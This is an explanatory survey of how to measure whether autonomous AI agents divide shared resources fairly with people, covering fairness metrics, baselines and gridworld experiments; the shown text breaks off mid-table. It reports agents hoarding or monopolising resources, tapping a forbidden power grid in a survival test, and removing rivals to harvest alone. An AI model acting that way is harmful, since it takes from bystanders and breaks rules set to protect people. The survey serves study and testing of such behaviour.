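# Measuring how autonomous agents divide shared resources with people

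## What is shared, who takes part and what a test must specify

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions by itself over several steps, and an agent that works among people often uses resources they need too. For example, a manager asks a scheduling assistant to keep the calendar in good order, and it reserves the few meeting rooms every week at the hours that suit the manager best. The manager's colleagues then have trouble finding anywhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this example to make the point that the assistant need not know about the colleagues or mean them harm, since it can treat their lost flexibility as one more feature of its surroundings.

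The manager here is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Each colleague is a bystander, someone the agent affects while serving someone else. Whether the assistant took more than a fair share for its principal depends on how many rooms there are, how many the manager needed, and what the colleagues would have had without the assistant. A researcher testing an agent for fair sharing has to settle these points before the test begins, and the choices limit what the result can show.

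### The resource

Studies of how autonomous agents divide resources with people use four kinds of shared resource: a stock that regrows, a fixed sum or surplus, capacity that slows when crowded, and physical space.

A fishery is the standard example of a stock that regrows. Economists class it as a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and any fish one boat lands is no longer available to the others. The fish left in the water breed, so each catch partly determines the later supply. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called GovSim, in which language models (AI systems trained on text) decide how much fish to take from a shared lake. Such a test has to run for many rounds, because a monthly catch that looks harmless at first can empty the lake within a year.

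When two players divide a fixed sum of 100 points, the split does not affect how much they can share later, and each point one player gets is a point the other does not. The same is true of the surplus from a sale once the parties have agreed to trade, since the price only decides how the buyer and seller divide the total gain. An equal split is the obvious standard of fairness here, but people do not always keep to it. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. People give away 28% on average in the published results that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses for human comparison. An agent that kept 70 of 100 points would therefore seem greedy if the standard were an equal split, even though it would be close to the human average of 72.

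Roads are different again, because today's drivers leave the road intact for tomorrow's, but each extra driver slows down the others. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a game with two identical roads. The journey time on each rises with the share of drivers who choose it, from 20 minutes when the road is empty to 100 minutes when everyone takes it. If the drivers split evenly, each journey takes 60 minutes.

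Physical space is often all or nothing, because only one party can use it at a time. Yang and colleagues ran their experiments in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which simulated characters move. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square that the bystander was trying to reach, then stayed on that square for the rest of the episode. The bystander's share of the square was zero while the assistant occupied it, though the square would have been free again as soon as the assistant moved. A meeting room is similarly unavailable to others while it is booked.

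With some of these resources, private interest conflicts with the common interest. *Social dilemmas* (1980), a review article in psychology, defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff from the uncooperative choice, whatever the others do, but all are better off if everybody cooperates than if nobody does. The meeting rooms could become a social dilemma if every employee had an assistant. Each employee would gain by reserving early and often, but if they all did so, the calendar would fill with bookings for rooms that stay empty. Dividing a fixed 100 points is not a social dilemma, because a bigger share for one player leaves the total unchanged. The two-road game is not one either. Ezaki and colleagues point out that an even split gives the lowest average journey time and also leaves no driver with a reason to switch. Agents that all crowd onto one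 road have failed to coordinate, so their long journeys should not be read as greed.

The tragedy of the commons is the social dilemma of a shared stock. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. Adding the animal is therefore profitable, and so is adding the next. Every other herdsman makes the same calculation, and the pasture is ruined. Hardin presented this as close to inevitable, but later fieldwork on fisheries and irrigation systems found many groups that sustained a common resource for long periods by deciding who could use it, watching one another and penalising those who broke the rules. In laboratory experiments, strangers who cannot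 talk take too much, and letting them talk reduces the total. So a test of agents in a commons has to state whether the parties can communicate and whether they can punish, because an agent that depletes a resource when it cannot communicate may be doing what people would have done in the same situation.

### Whom the agent takes for

An agent can take a shared resource for its own use. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four simulated agents each lose one unit of power per turn and try to last 13 turns. Each agent can draw on a shared battery to keep itself running.

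The scheduling assistant takes shared resources on behalf of a principal, as most commercial agents do. Training can make an agent one-sided. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Yang and colleagues trained their assistant this way and rewarded it only for what it did for its user, so the bystander's losses did not reduce its reward.

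An agent can also divide something among other parties without getting a share. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises the question of whether AI agents should take a more active part in allocating resources fairly, and includes burdens such as risk and pollution among the things to allocate. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work in which language models often put efficiency ahead of equality when they allocated resources over a long period.

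Fairness to people comes up most directly when the agent takes a share of the resource, for itself or for a principal. Other people go without whatever it takes, and its objective gives it a reason to take more. An agent that only divides the resource among others has no stake in the result. If it divides badly, it has misjudged their claims, as a human arbitrator might, and a large literature on fair division already covers that problem.

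When an agent takes a resource for its principal rather than for itself, a person benefits, as the manager does from a better calendar. A test must therefore record both the principal's gain and the bystander's loss. If it scored only the loss, it would fail an assistant that did its principal a great deal of good with very little harm to others. It also matters which people have the strong agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* considers the case in which agents of well-resourced users keep monopolising appointment slots, and suggests that the platform's operator could respond with caps or priority queues.

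### Hoarding, monopolising and over-use

"Taking too much" covers at least three failures, and an agent can commit any one of them without the others.

Hoarding means keeping more than one can use while others go short. Hammond and colleagues give a small-scale example in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. This is not over-use, because no restaurant is worse off the next day. To detect hoarding, a researcher needs to know what the agent holds, what it or its principal can use, and whether anyone else went without. Mohammadi and Yavari's Greed Index covers part of this. It compares the power that the whole group acquired with the least that would have kept every agent alive. A high value shows that the group took more than it needed, but not that anyone went short, and because the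 index is a group total, it cannot identify the agent responsible. Their choice of supply levels is more helpful, because in two of their three settings the agents start with enough power to survive without drawing any, so need cannot explain what they take.

Monopolising means shutting others out of a resource, whether or not one uses it up. The gridworld assistant did this when it parked on the bystander's square. It piled up nothing and wore nothing out, and counting its possessions would have given a total of one square. A test for monopolising should compare what the bystander can reach or do with and without the agent there. Yang and colleagues measured this through the bystander's empowerment, which is how much the bystander's own actions determine which future states come about.

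That comparison needs a baseline, the situation the outcome is compared with. Yang and colleagues used an assistant that acts at random. This is reasonable, but it differs from having no assistant, because one that moves boxes at random may also sometimes get in the way. Their results therefore show how much worse or better off a bystander is with a trained assistant than with a random one. An office deciding whether to buy a scheduling assistant would want to compare having the assistant with having none.

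Over-use means withdrawing more in total than the resource can replace. It can happen even when everyone takes an equal share. Suppose five boats each land the same catch, sell every fish and keep nobody out of the harbour. If their total catch is too big, the lake still empties. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, would show perfect equality throughout the decline. Detecting over-use requires a record of the stock over time, compared with the rate at which it regrows. Over-use and unequal division also need different remedies. A limit on the total catch prevents over-use, but it does not help the other four boats if one boat holds the entire quota.

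Agents can also underuse a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that choose without seeing one another's choices, concentrate their requests and leave capacity idle elsewhere. Such a group would pass a test that measured only depletion.

### Who stands in for the people

Study titles often mention humans when no human took part. The "human" may be a paid participant, a program following rules, a language model playing a person, or a sentence in the prompt (the text that describes the situation to the model).

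Real participants give the most direct evidence. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 480 people for their road game, half of them in all-human groups and half in groups that mixed people with agents. The people in the mixed groups increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. A researcher who had replaced the people with a program would have had to guess that response in advance. Experiments like this can show how people adapt to agents and who ends up worse off, which a group average can hide. But they are still games, with lower stakes than a missed shift at work, and people may tolerate things in an hour-long session that they would fight over in an office.

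A program following rules has the opposite strengths. The user and the bystander in the gridworld experiments are programs that plan a route to a goal and follow it, without learning from what the assistant does to them. Because they apply the same rules beside every assistant, the researcher can attribute any difference in the outcome to the assistant. However, they never complain, book earlier or ask the manager to give up a room, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt. The experiments can therefore show that an assistant trained to help one party will sometimes harm another, but not how much harm remains once people have had a chance to react.

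A language model playing a person can react to the agent and costs little, but how far to trust it depends on how closely it resembles people, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On a 100-point scale of likeness to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could change an agent's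 success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Neither of those studies involved a scarce resource, but if the bias they found carried over, an agent that took too much would meet little resistance from a simulated person who rarely objects. Bin Tareaf comes closer to the subject with a public-goods game, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a common pool. Eight of eleven models made first contributions close to those of people, but none of them matched the amount people contribute after repeated rounds. Changes unrelated to the game also affected behaviour. In one model, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered cooperation by 58 points. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulated societies can support only exploratory claims. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones might do better, though Zhou and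 colleagues found that greater general ability did not reliably make a model a more faithful stand-in for a person.

In some studies, the people exist only as a sentence in the prompt. Besides the shared battery, Mohammadi and Yavari gave their agents access to a second source of power, with the warning "This grid powers human hospitals and homes." The prompt then forbids using the grid and calls doing so a major ethical violation. The experimenters count how many times an agent taps it. This is a fair test of whether a model respects an explicit ban that protects people when breaking it would benefit the agent, and whether it continues to do so as power runs short. But no patient, real or simulated, depends on the grid, so the test cannot measure what anyone would lose. Because the prompt states that people rely on the resource, the test also doesn't show whether an agent would notice this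 by itself, which the scheduling assistant fails to do.

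## Measures of a fair division

Suppose an AI agent and four people share 100 units of a resource, such as dollars, tons of fish or hours on a server. The agent takes 40 units and each person takes 15. Two of the most widely used measures of inequality have the same value for this division as for one in which the agent gets nothing and each person gets 25.

In the formulas below, n is the number of parties, x₁ to xₙ are the amounts they hold, and T is the total of those amounts.

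### The agent's share and the gap

The simplest measure is the agent's share of the total:

agent's share = amount the agent holds / T

In the example this is 40/100, or 0.4, which is twice the equal share of 0.2. When several agents and several people take part, a researcher can compare the averages of the two groups:

gap = (amount held by agents / number of agents) − (amount held by people / number of people)

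The gap in the example is 40 − 15, or 25 units. Both measures depend on which party is the agent. If the agent swapped allocations with one of the people, its share would fall to 0.15 and the gap would become −6.25. Neither measure depends on how the people divide the rest. If one person held 60 units and the other three had none, the agent's share would still be 0.4 and the gap would still be 25.

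### The Gini coefficient and Jain's index

Corrado Gini, an Italian statistician, wanted a general measure of how much the values in a set differ from one another. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, found no fewer than 13 formulations of it in Gini's 1912 book on variability. Gini went on to measure the concentration of wealth in 1914, and Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, credits the exact formula in use today to Gaetano Pietra, who published it a year later:

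G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nT)

The numerator is the sum of the differences between all pairs of parties, counting each pair twice. In the example, the agent's share differs from each of the other four by 25 units, and those four are equal, so the numerator is 2 × 4 × 25 = 200. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so the coefficient is 0.2.

The coefficient's highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, which is well below 1 in small groups. If one party took everything, the coefficient would be 0.8 among five parties and 0.5 between two. A coefficient of 0.4 is close to the maximum in a two-player game but only half the maximum among five. Gini's own ratio of 1914 can reach 1 in a group of any size, and it would give 0.25 for the example. But it changes when the whole population is duplicated. Pellegrino counts this against it, since a good measure of inequality should be the same for a town as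 for two identical copies of the town taken together.

Studies of agents often report equality as 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses this measure for simulated agents that learned to harvest apples, and *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for GovSim, the test with the shared lake.

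Jain's index comes from computer engineering. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted to measure how evenly a shared computer system treats its users, and they found fault with the measures then available. Suppose three users receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars. The variance is 4, but it becomes 40,000 if one counts in cents. The ratio of the smallest amount to the largest avoids that problem, but it remains 1/5 when the middle user's 3 dollars become 4. They proposed instead:

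J = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²)

For the example, J = 100² / (5 × (40² + 4 × 15²)) = 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. The index is 1 when all amounts are equal and 1/n when one of n parties has everything. If 10 of 100 people split all the money equally and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.1, the fraction of people who received any.

Jain and colleagues thought that a fair division could be unequal. They divide each customer's amount by that customer's right to the resource before applying the formula, for example when one customer pays twice as much as another. If the agent's principal had paid for twice as much as each person in the example, the index would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. The formula does not determine these rights, so the researcher has to decide them.

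If the agent and one of the people swap shares, so that the person holds 40 units and the agent 15, the Gini coefficient is still 0.2 and Jain's index is still 0.8. Economists want this property, called anonymity, because a measure of income inequality should not depend on who is rich. It is a serious drawback in a test of an AI agent, which is meant to show whether the division favored the agent or the people.

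The Gini coefficient is 0.2 and Jain's index is 0.8 whether the agent takes nothing and the four people get 25 units each, or the agent takes 40 of the 100 units and they get 15 each. If the agent's take rises from 0 to 40 and the people divide the rest equally, both indices improve until the agent takes 20, when the division is perfectly equal, and then worsen to their starting values. A researcher who reported only these two indices could not distinguish an agent that took twice an equal share from one that took nothing.

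The same caution applies to published scores. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit to a group that had learned to share a resource, equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 on a scale of 100. Equality could fall like this whether the newcomer took much more than the others or much less, so readers need the individual catches to tell which happened.

### The smallest share and the product of gains

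Someone worried about people going without may care less about the spread than about the worst-off party. The measure for this is the smallest share, which is 15 in the example. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) calls it egalitarian welfare and treats it as one of two main aims for a fair division. It is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how much the other parties have above that minimum. It would be 15 whether the other three people held 15 units each or 20.

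The other aim is Nash welfare, which multiplies the amounts together and takes the nth root:

Nash welfare = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The product in the example is 40 × 15⁴ = 2,025,000, and its fifth root is 18.25, compared with 20 for an equal division. If 5 units move from the agent to one of the people, the total remains 100 and the smallest share remains 15, since three people still have 15, but the product rises to 2,362,500. *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) describes the measure as a balance between the sum, which is unaffected by inequality, and the smallest share, which depends only on the worst-off.

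In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect from a deal that could benefit both. He measured each person's gain relative to what that person would get without an agreement, and set three conditions on the deal. First, no other available deal may be better for both. Second, if the two would settle on a deal, they must still settle on it when some of the other deals are no longer available. Third, if the situation is symmetric, they must gain equally.

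These conditions single out the deal with the largest product of gains. Nash measured gains in utility, a number for how much a person wants something. Its units are arbitrary, so one can rescale each person's utility until the deal with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the largest-product deal would have a product above 1. Nash then enlarged the set of deals to a symmetric square that contains all the real ones and none with a total above 2. Within the square, the first and third conditions leave only the deal that gives each person 1. By the second condition, removing the added deals does not change the choice.

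Nash's bargaining solution need not give both people numerically equal gains. In his example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a pen, a knife and other small goods, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. These gains are measured on separate scales, so the larger number doesn't mean that Bill did better. If the two can also pay each other in money, and both value it at face value, the solution gives them the same profit.

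Nash also assumed that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. This is reasonable for a sale, but it fails for the scheduling assistant that reserves the meeting rooms, because the colleagues never agreed to anything and cannot return to the position they would have had without a deal. In such cases, Nash welfare can still describe who holds what, but the argument for treating it as the right standard no longer applies.

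### Proportionality and envy-freeness

All the measures so far compare amounts. Proportionality and envy-freeness instead depend on how much each party values what it receives, and a division either satisfies each criterion or fails it.

The mathematical study of fair division began during the Second World War with three Polish mathematicians, Hugo Steinhaus, Bronislaw Knaster and Stefan Banach. MacTutor's *Knaster*, a page on the history of mathematics, illustrates their problem with parents who leave a family home to three children. Nobody can cut the house in three, so how can each child come away feeling fairly treated? The usual minimum is proportionality, which *An Algorithm for the Proportional Division of Indivisible Items* defines as giving every party at least 1/n of the value it places on the whole:

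vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n for every party i

Here M is everything to be divided, Aᵢ is the portion party i receives, and vᵢ is the value party i places on a portion. If all units are alike, the four people in the example hold 15 but proportionality requires 20, so the division is not proportional.

Envy-freeness requires that no party would rather have another's portion:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of parties i and j

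The economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian developed this standard, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin relied on it heavily in his 1981 theory of equality of resources, according to an *Editors' Note* introducing a later essay by Varian. The standard alone is too easy to satisfy, since nobody envies anybody if all 100 units are destroyed. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, therefore called a division fair only if it is also efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another.

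With identical units, everyone with 15 envies the party with 40. But suppose the units are hours on a server, and the agent's 40 hours are all at night. The people work by day and value a night hour at a quarter of a daytime hour. To each of them, the agent's portion is worth 10 and their own 15 daytime hours are worth 15, so nobody envies the agent. The whole supply is worth 4 × 15 + 10 = 70 to each person, and a fifth of that is 14, so the division is also proportional. The agent is behaving well by fitting its work into hours that people value less, but the Gini coefficient of the hours is still 0.2 because it doesn't account for when the hours fall.

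When the values of separate items add up, envy-freeness implies proportionality, because a party that likes its own portion at least as much as each of the n portions must hold at least 1/n of the total value. For finely divisible resources, the division with the highest Nash welfare (the product of gains) is also proportional. According to *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022), it gives every party at least 1/n of what that party would get from having everything.

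Items that can't be split are harder to divide fairly. If two people want the only meeting room at ten o'clock, no assignment of the room is proportional or envy-free. Researchers therefore use weaker criteria, such as envy-freeness up to one good, which permits envy if removing a single item from the other party's portion would end it. Maximising Nash welfare always meets this criterion when each party's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for the individual items. It has been proved that no other rule that ranks divisions by the parties' utilities does so, and *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) extends this result to criteria that allow the removal of any fixed number of items.

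### Thresholds of need and of regrowth

If every amount in the example is halved, the agent has 20 units and each person has 7.5. The Gini coefficient is still 0.2 and Jain's index is still 0.8, because both depend only on proportions. This makes them useful for comparing countries with different currencies, but neither measures whether people have enough. If each person needs 10 units to get by, the halving leaves all four people short when they previously had enough.

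The economist Hugh Dalton made a related complaint in 1920, in a passage that Pellegrino quotes. He argued that economists care mainly about how the distribution of income affects welfare, and much less about the distribution itself. A distribution that gives five people 1 unit each is as equal as one that gives them 1,000 units each.

Jain and colleagues offered a partial remedy for cases where users have different demands. They replace each amount with the fraction of the party's demand that it meets, capped at 1 because a party gains nothing from receiving more than it wants. If the agent also needs 10 units, it scores 1 after the halving and each person scores 0.75. Jain's index for these fractions is 0.98, which suggests near-perfect fairness even though every person lacks a quarter of what they need. The index would be 1 if all five parties got half of what they need.

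A measure used under scarcity therefore needs an explicit threshold of need. With dᵢ for the need of party i, the total shortfall is:

shortfall = Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − xᵢ)

The four people are each 2.5 units short, or 10 in total. The agent has 10 units more than it needs, enough to cover the whole shortfall. If the agent instead needed 20 units, the five parties would need 60 between them and have only 50. Someone would go short whatever the agent did, and the dispute would be over whose need comes first. A test that does not specify how much the agent needs cannot distinguish these two situations.

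A stock that regrows adds another threshold, the most that can be taken without reducing the later stock. In the lake that Piatti and colleagues simulated, the fish left at the end of a month double, up to a limit of 100 tons, so fishers can take 50 tons from a full lake without reducing the next month's stock. If the units in the example are tons of fish, the original catches (one of 40 and four of 15) total 100 tons and empty the lake, while the halved catches total 50 tons and allow it to recover completely. The halved catches also leave all four people short, so need and conservation conflict. The Gini coefficient is 0.2 in both cases.

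Piatti and colleagues measure over-use as the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable limit. As printed, their formula compares each party's catch with the limit for the whole lake. Applied literally to the example, over-use would be zero because no single catch is above 50 tons, even though the lake is empty. Comparing the total catch with the limit avoids this problem. Perolat and colleagues record the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is earlier when a group strips the stock at the start. They report this alongside total reward, equality and how often agents stay clear of one another's attacks. They argue that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests.

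### The choice of baseline

None of these measures shows what the people lost because of the agent. For that, a researcher needs to know what each person would have had otherwise. With bᵢ for that amount:

people's loss = Σ (bᵢ − xᵢ), added up over the people only

Suppose the four people would have shared all 100 units equally without the agent. Each would have had 25 and now has 15, so together they lost 40. Now suppose instead that the agent produced 40 of the 100 units. Without it, the people would have had 60 units to share, or 15 each, so they lost nothing. The agent's share, the gap, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index are the same in both cases.

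Other baselines give different results. The people together receive 20 units less than they would under an equal five-way split. If the agent replaced an employee who used to take 30 units and leave 17.5 for each of the others, the people lost 10 units in total. The right baseline depends on the decision at hand, and a company that is replacing an employee should compare the agent with that employee. Using an equal split as the baseline assumes that the parties are entitled to equal shares, which needs a separate argument.

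A loss of zero does not prove that a division is fair, either. If the agent could produce the extra 40 units only by using something that belonged to the people, such as their data or land, the 40 units are a surplus from cooperation. Nash's rule, extended to five parties who value units equally, would give each party 8 of them, leaving each person with 23 units and the agent with 8. If the agent could have made the 40 units by itself, there is no joint surplus and the rule gives the people nothing extra.

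The product of gains can be badly misleading when people lose. In the case where the people would have had 25 each, the agent gains 40 and each person's gain is −10. The product is 40 × (−10)⁴ = 400,000, which is large and positive because the four minus signs cancel. For this reason, *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* applies Nash welfare only when no party's utility is negative.

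### Whether the agent's holdings count

So far the agent has counted as a fifth party with the same standing as the people, which has odd consequences. If the agent takes nothing and each person has 25 units, the smallest share and the Nash welfare are both zero, because the agent has nothing. Both measures therefore rank this division below the original one, in which the agent takes 40 of the people's 100 units.

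Researchers often have good reason to count every agent alike. Perolat and colleagues, for example, add up all the rewards in their simulation, which contains only artificial agents and serves as a model of how human communities use a commons. When real people are among the parties, an artificial agent's reward is a poor substitute for welfare because a programmer chose it. Doubling the agent's reward for each apple it collects would double its contribution to the total without changing anything that happens. Whether any AI system has morally relevant welfare is an open question, and a high reward is not evidence that it does.

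If the agent's 40 units count as nobody's welfare, the comparison includes only the four people. Each has 15 units, so the Gini coefficient is 0 and Jain's index is 1. Neither index reflects what the agent took, which shows only in the people's total of 60 units instead of 100. A study that leaves the agent out therefore has to report how much the people hold as well as how evenly they hold it.

An agent that works for a principal holds its units on the principal's behalf. If the principal is one of the four people, that person controls 15 + 40 = 55 units and the others have 15 each. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.3 and Jain's index falls to 0.68. The same physical division can therefore have a Gini coefficient of 0, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on whose welfare the agent's units count toward.

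For commercial agents, adding the agent's holdings to its principal's seems the best default to me, mainly because counting agents separately favors people who run more of them. Suppose one of the four people runs three agents, and all seven parties get equal portions of the 100 units. The Gini coefficient is 0 if each agent counts as a party, but the person with the agents controls 57 units and the others have 14 each. Since software is easy to copy, people could increase their share by starting more agents.

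The default has exceptions. An agent may use up its 40 units of server capacity answering questions for all four people, who then receive the benefit. The principal may be a company, whose gains spread to owners and customers outside the test. An agent in a simulation may have no principal, like the ones that Mohammadi and Yavari placed around a shared battery. Publishing how much each party held and who works for whom lets readers repeat the calculation under a different assumption.

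### What people and language models accept as fair

Formal criteria conflict on many divisions, so it helps to know which divisions people accept. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers to division problems with the answers 150 people gave to the same problems in an earlier study.

In each problem, the participant was one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. Participants learned what each item was worth to them and which items they would receive. Some saw only their own items, while others saw everyone's. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would like to swap with another pirate. Declining to swap counted as accepting the division as fair. Each of the 150 people answered ten questions, and each model answered every person's ten questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per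 model.

The researchers tested envy-freeness, proportionality and three weaker criteria. In one of their problems, the participant values the whole treasure at $241 and receives items worth $58, slightly less than a quarter. Two other pirates hold items that the participant values at $73 and $93. Without their most valuable items, those bundles would be worth $25 and $53, both less than $58, so for the participant the division is envy-free up to one good. Proportionality up to one good permits a share below a quarter if one more item would raise it to that level. The maximin share is the most that participants could guarantee themselves by sorting the treasure into four piles and receiving the worst one.

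Percentage of divisions judged fair or acceptable:

| Criterion the division meets | People | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | 80.8 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Proportionality | 66.3 | 58.3 | 47.3 |
| Proportionality up to one good | 48.0 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Maximin share | 46.0 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | 39.2 | 34.2 | 4.2 |

People and models agree that envy-free divisions are the fairest and that proportional ones come next. They differ on the approximate criteria, which people accept a little under half the time. GPT-5.6-Terra (the newest model in the comparison) and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never accept them, but DeepSeek-70B accepts them at close to the human rates. Models with greater reasoning ability did not match people more closely. The seven models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the person who had faced the same question between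 55% and 67% of the time, and Phi-4, one of the smallest, matched most often.

Every question concerns the participant's own share, so a model that rejects a share most people would take is holding out for more. This strictness is not evidence of a strong sense of fairness. The swaps also suggest self-interest. When a swap would have helped only the participant, people made it 72% of the time, and four of the seven models made it at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, at 35%. When a swap would have helped another pirate but hurt the participant, people made it 17% of the time, six models never made it, and the seventh made it 2% of the time. The models did make more of the swaps that left both sides at least as well off, 80% or more compared with 48% for people.

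Whether people or models appear to consider a division fair can also depend on how they are asked. People judged 73% of divisions acceptable when asked about their share, but kept their own items only 31% of the time when offered a swap. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own items, they mostly checked whether they had received a quarter of the value. When offered a swap in a division that was not envy-free, they mostly reasoned about their own payoff.

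These results matter for any test in which a language model plays the person or grades the outcome. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers object too little when an agent makes a mistake, whereas a simulated pirate would usually object too much, so a researcher could not apply the same correction to both. Han and colleagues add that, when no exactly fair division exists, strict models could do harm as negotiators by refusing approximate divisions that the people they represent would have accepted.

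The study has clear limits. The human answers came mostly from the United States and Canada, and no pirate had a greater need than the others or had done more to find the treasure. The models judged divisions that someone else had made, so the study didn't test how an agent behaves when it can take resources itself. The study also doesn't cover the halved example, because a person who has 7.5 units and needs 10 has a complaint that none of the five criteria takes into account.

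### Matching the measure to the resource

Some experiments record outcomes other than amounts held, such as a bystander's loss of empowerment, how often an agent takes what its instructions forbid, or unequal travel times. The choice of baseline and the agent's standing matter for these outcomes too. The table shows where each measure of amounts is useful.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Resource it suits |
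|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share | How much of the total the agent took | Whether people have enough, and how they divide the rest | A fixed sum or a surplus |
| Gap between average agent and average person | An advantage of agents over people | Inequality among the people | A fixed sum, or a stock with a record of each party's take |
| Gini coefficient | Uneven amounts across a whole group | Who came out ahead, unmet need, depletion | Total takings from a stock, among parties of equal standing |
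| Jain's index | Uneven service, with allowance for different rights or demands | Who came out ahead, and shortages that affect everyone | Server capacity, network capacity and roads |
| Smallest share | A party left with little or nothing | Everyone above the bottom, and who took the rest | Power, water and other necessities |
| Nash welfare | Waste and inequality together | Who came out ahead, and losses below the baseline | A surplus that parties divide by consent |
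| Proportionality | A party with less than 1/n of the value by its own estimate | Differences in need | Sums and other resources that divide finely |
| Envy-freeness | A party that would prefer another's portion | Waste, and needs that no portion meets | Mixed goods, such as rooms at different hours |
| Shortfall from need | People without enough, and by how much | Inequality above the threshold, and who caused the shortage | Any resource under scarcity |
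| Loss against a baseline | What people lost because of the agent | Whether the baseline was fair | All kinds, including physical space |
| Total take against regrowth | Over-use | How the parties divided the take | A stock that regrows |

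## Gridworld experiments with trained agents

A gridworld is a small board on which agents can collect items and block one another's way. Researchers train the agents by reinforcement learning without telling them to share or to grab, so the agents' eventual behaviour depends on the reward and the layout. Researchers can change either one and train the agents again. The drawback is that all the experiments in this section involved only programs and no people.

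### Removing a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed time after an agent picks it. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and a rival hit twice leaves the board for a set time. Firing earns no points, so an agent benefits from it only by collecting apples alone while its rival is gone.

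The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, they counted how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were on the board. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. They had no reason to fire when apples grew back very quickly, because a single agent could not pick them fast enough to keep up. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always rose.

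Agents with larger neural networks (the part of the program that learns which action to choose) also fired more. In the study's second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more often, which suggests that stronger agents are not greedier in general. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to larger networks helping agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone.

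In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to later rewards also fired more, probably because aiming takes time and the extra apples come later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

The researchers then matched agents that had learned to fire often against agents that had not. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, where an agent does better by attacking whatever the other agent does. Two aggressive agents usually took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had.

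Gathering tests whether agents monopolise a resource, but it can't measure over-use, because the apples grow back on schedule however many the agents take. The rate at which agents fire at each other also doesn't reliably show how they divide the apples, since two agents that removed each other equally often could end up with equal harvests.

### A commons that agents can empty

In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, agents can deplete the shared apples because a picked apple grows back only if others remain nearby. At each step, an apple has a 10% chance of regrowing in an empty spot with more than four apples around it, and a 1% chance in a spot with one or two. If there are no apples around a spot, nothing regrows there until the game restarts. Twelve agents harvest the same orchard, and each can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

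The researchers followed four measures during training:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps |
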